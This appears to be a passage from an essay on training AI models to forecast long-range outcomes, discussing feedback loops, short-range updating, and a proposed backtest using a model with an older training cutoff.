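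The moon landing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. NASA tested engines on the ground and flew a series of simpler missions first, so its engineers got quick feedback on most parts of the plan. A company entering a new market can do something similar with trial launches, but a company buying a rival mostly cannot. Famous successes are also a selected sample, and some were partly luck.

People can work toward a result that is ten years away. A model like Requiem might have the ability to do this but not use it, because no reward in its training depended on a distant result. Recursive forecasting is meant to give the model an incentive to use that ability, but it would not supply knowledge the model lacks.

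A strategic adviser may not need to forecast far ahead if its client can change course. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that the most useful forecasters will probably be those who update their short-range forecasts well, because they can guide timely, smaller adjustments to policy. If a client reviews its plan every quarter, training the adviser on questions that resolve quickly could be valuable even if none of the skill extends to ten-year forecasts. This training would help less with decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as mergers.

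More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over five to eight. Developers could run a similar test on AI without waiting for new questions to resolve. They could take a model whose training text ends several years ago, train it only on questions from the following months that resolved within weeks, and test it on questions from the same period that took years to resolve. The model would be weaker than current ones, and the developers would have to keep later information out of its searches.
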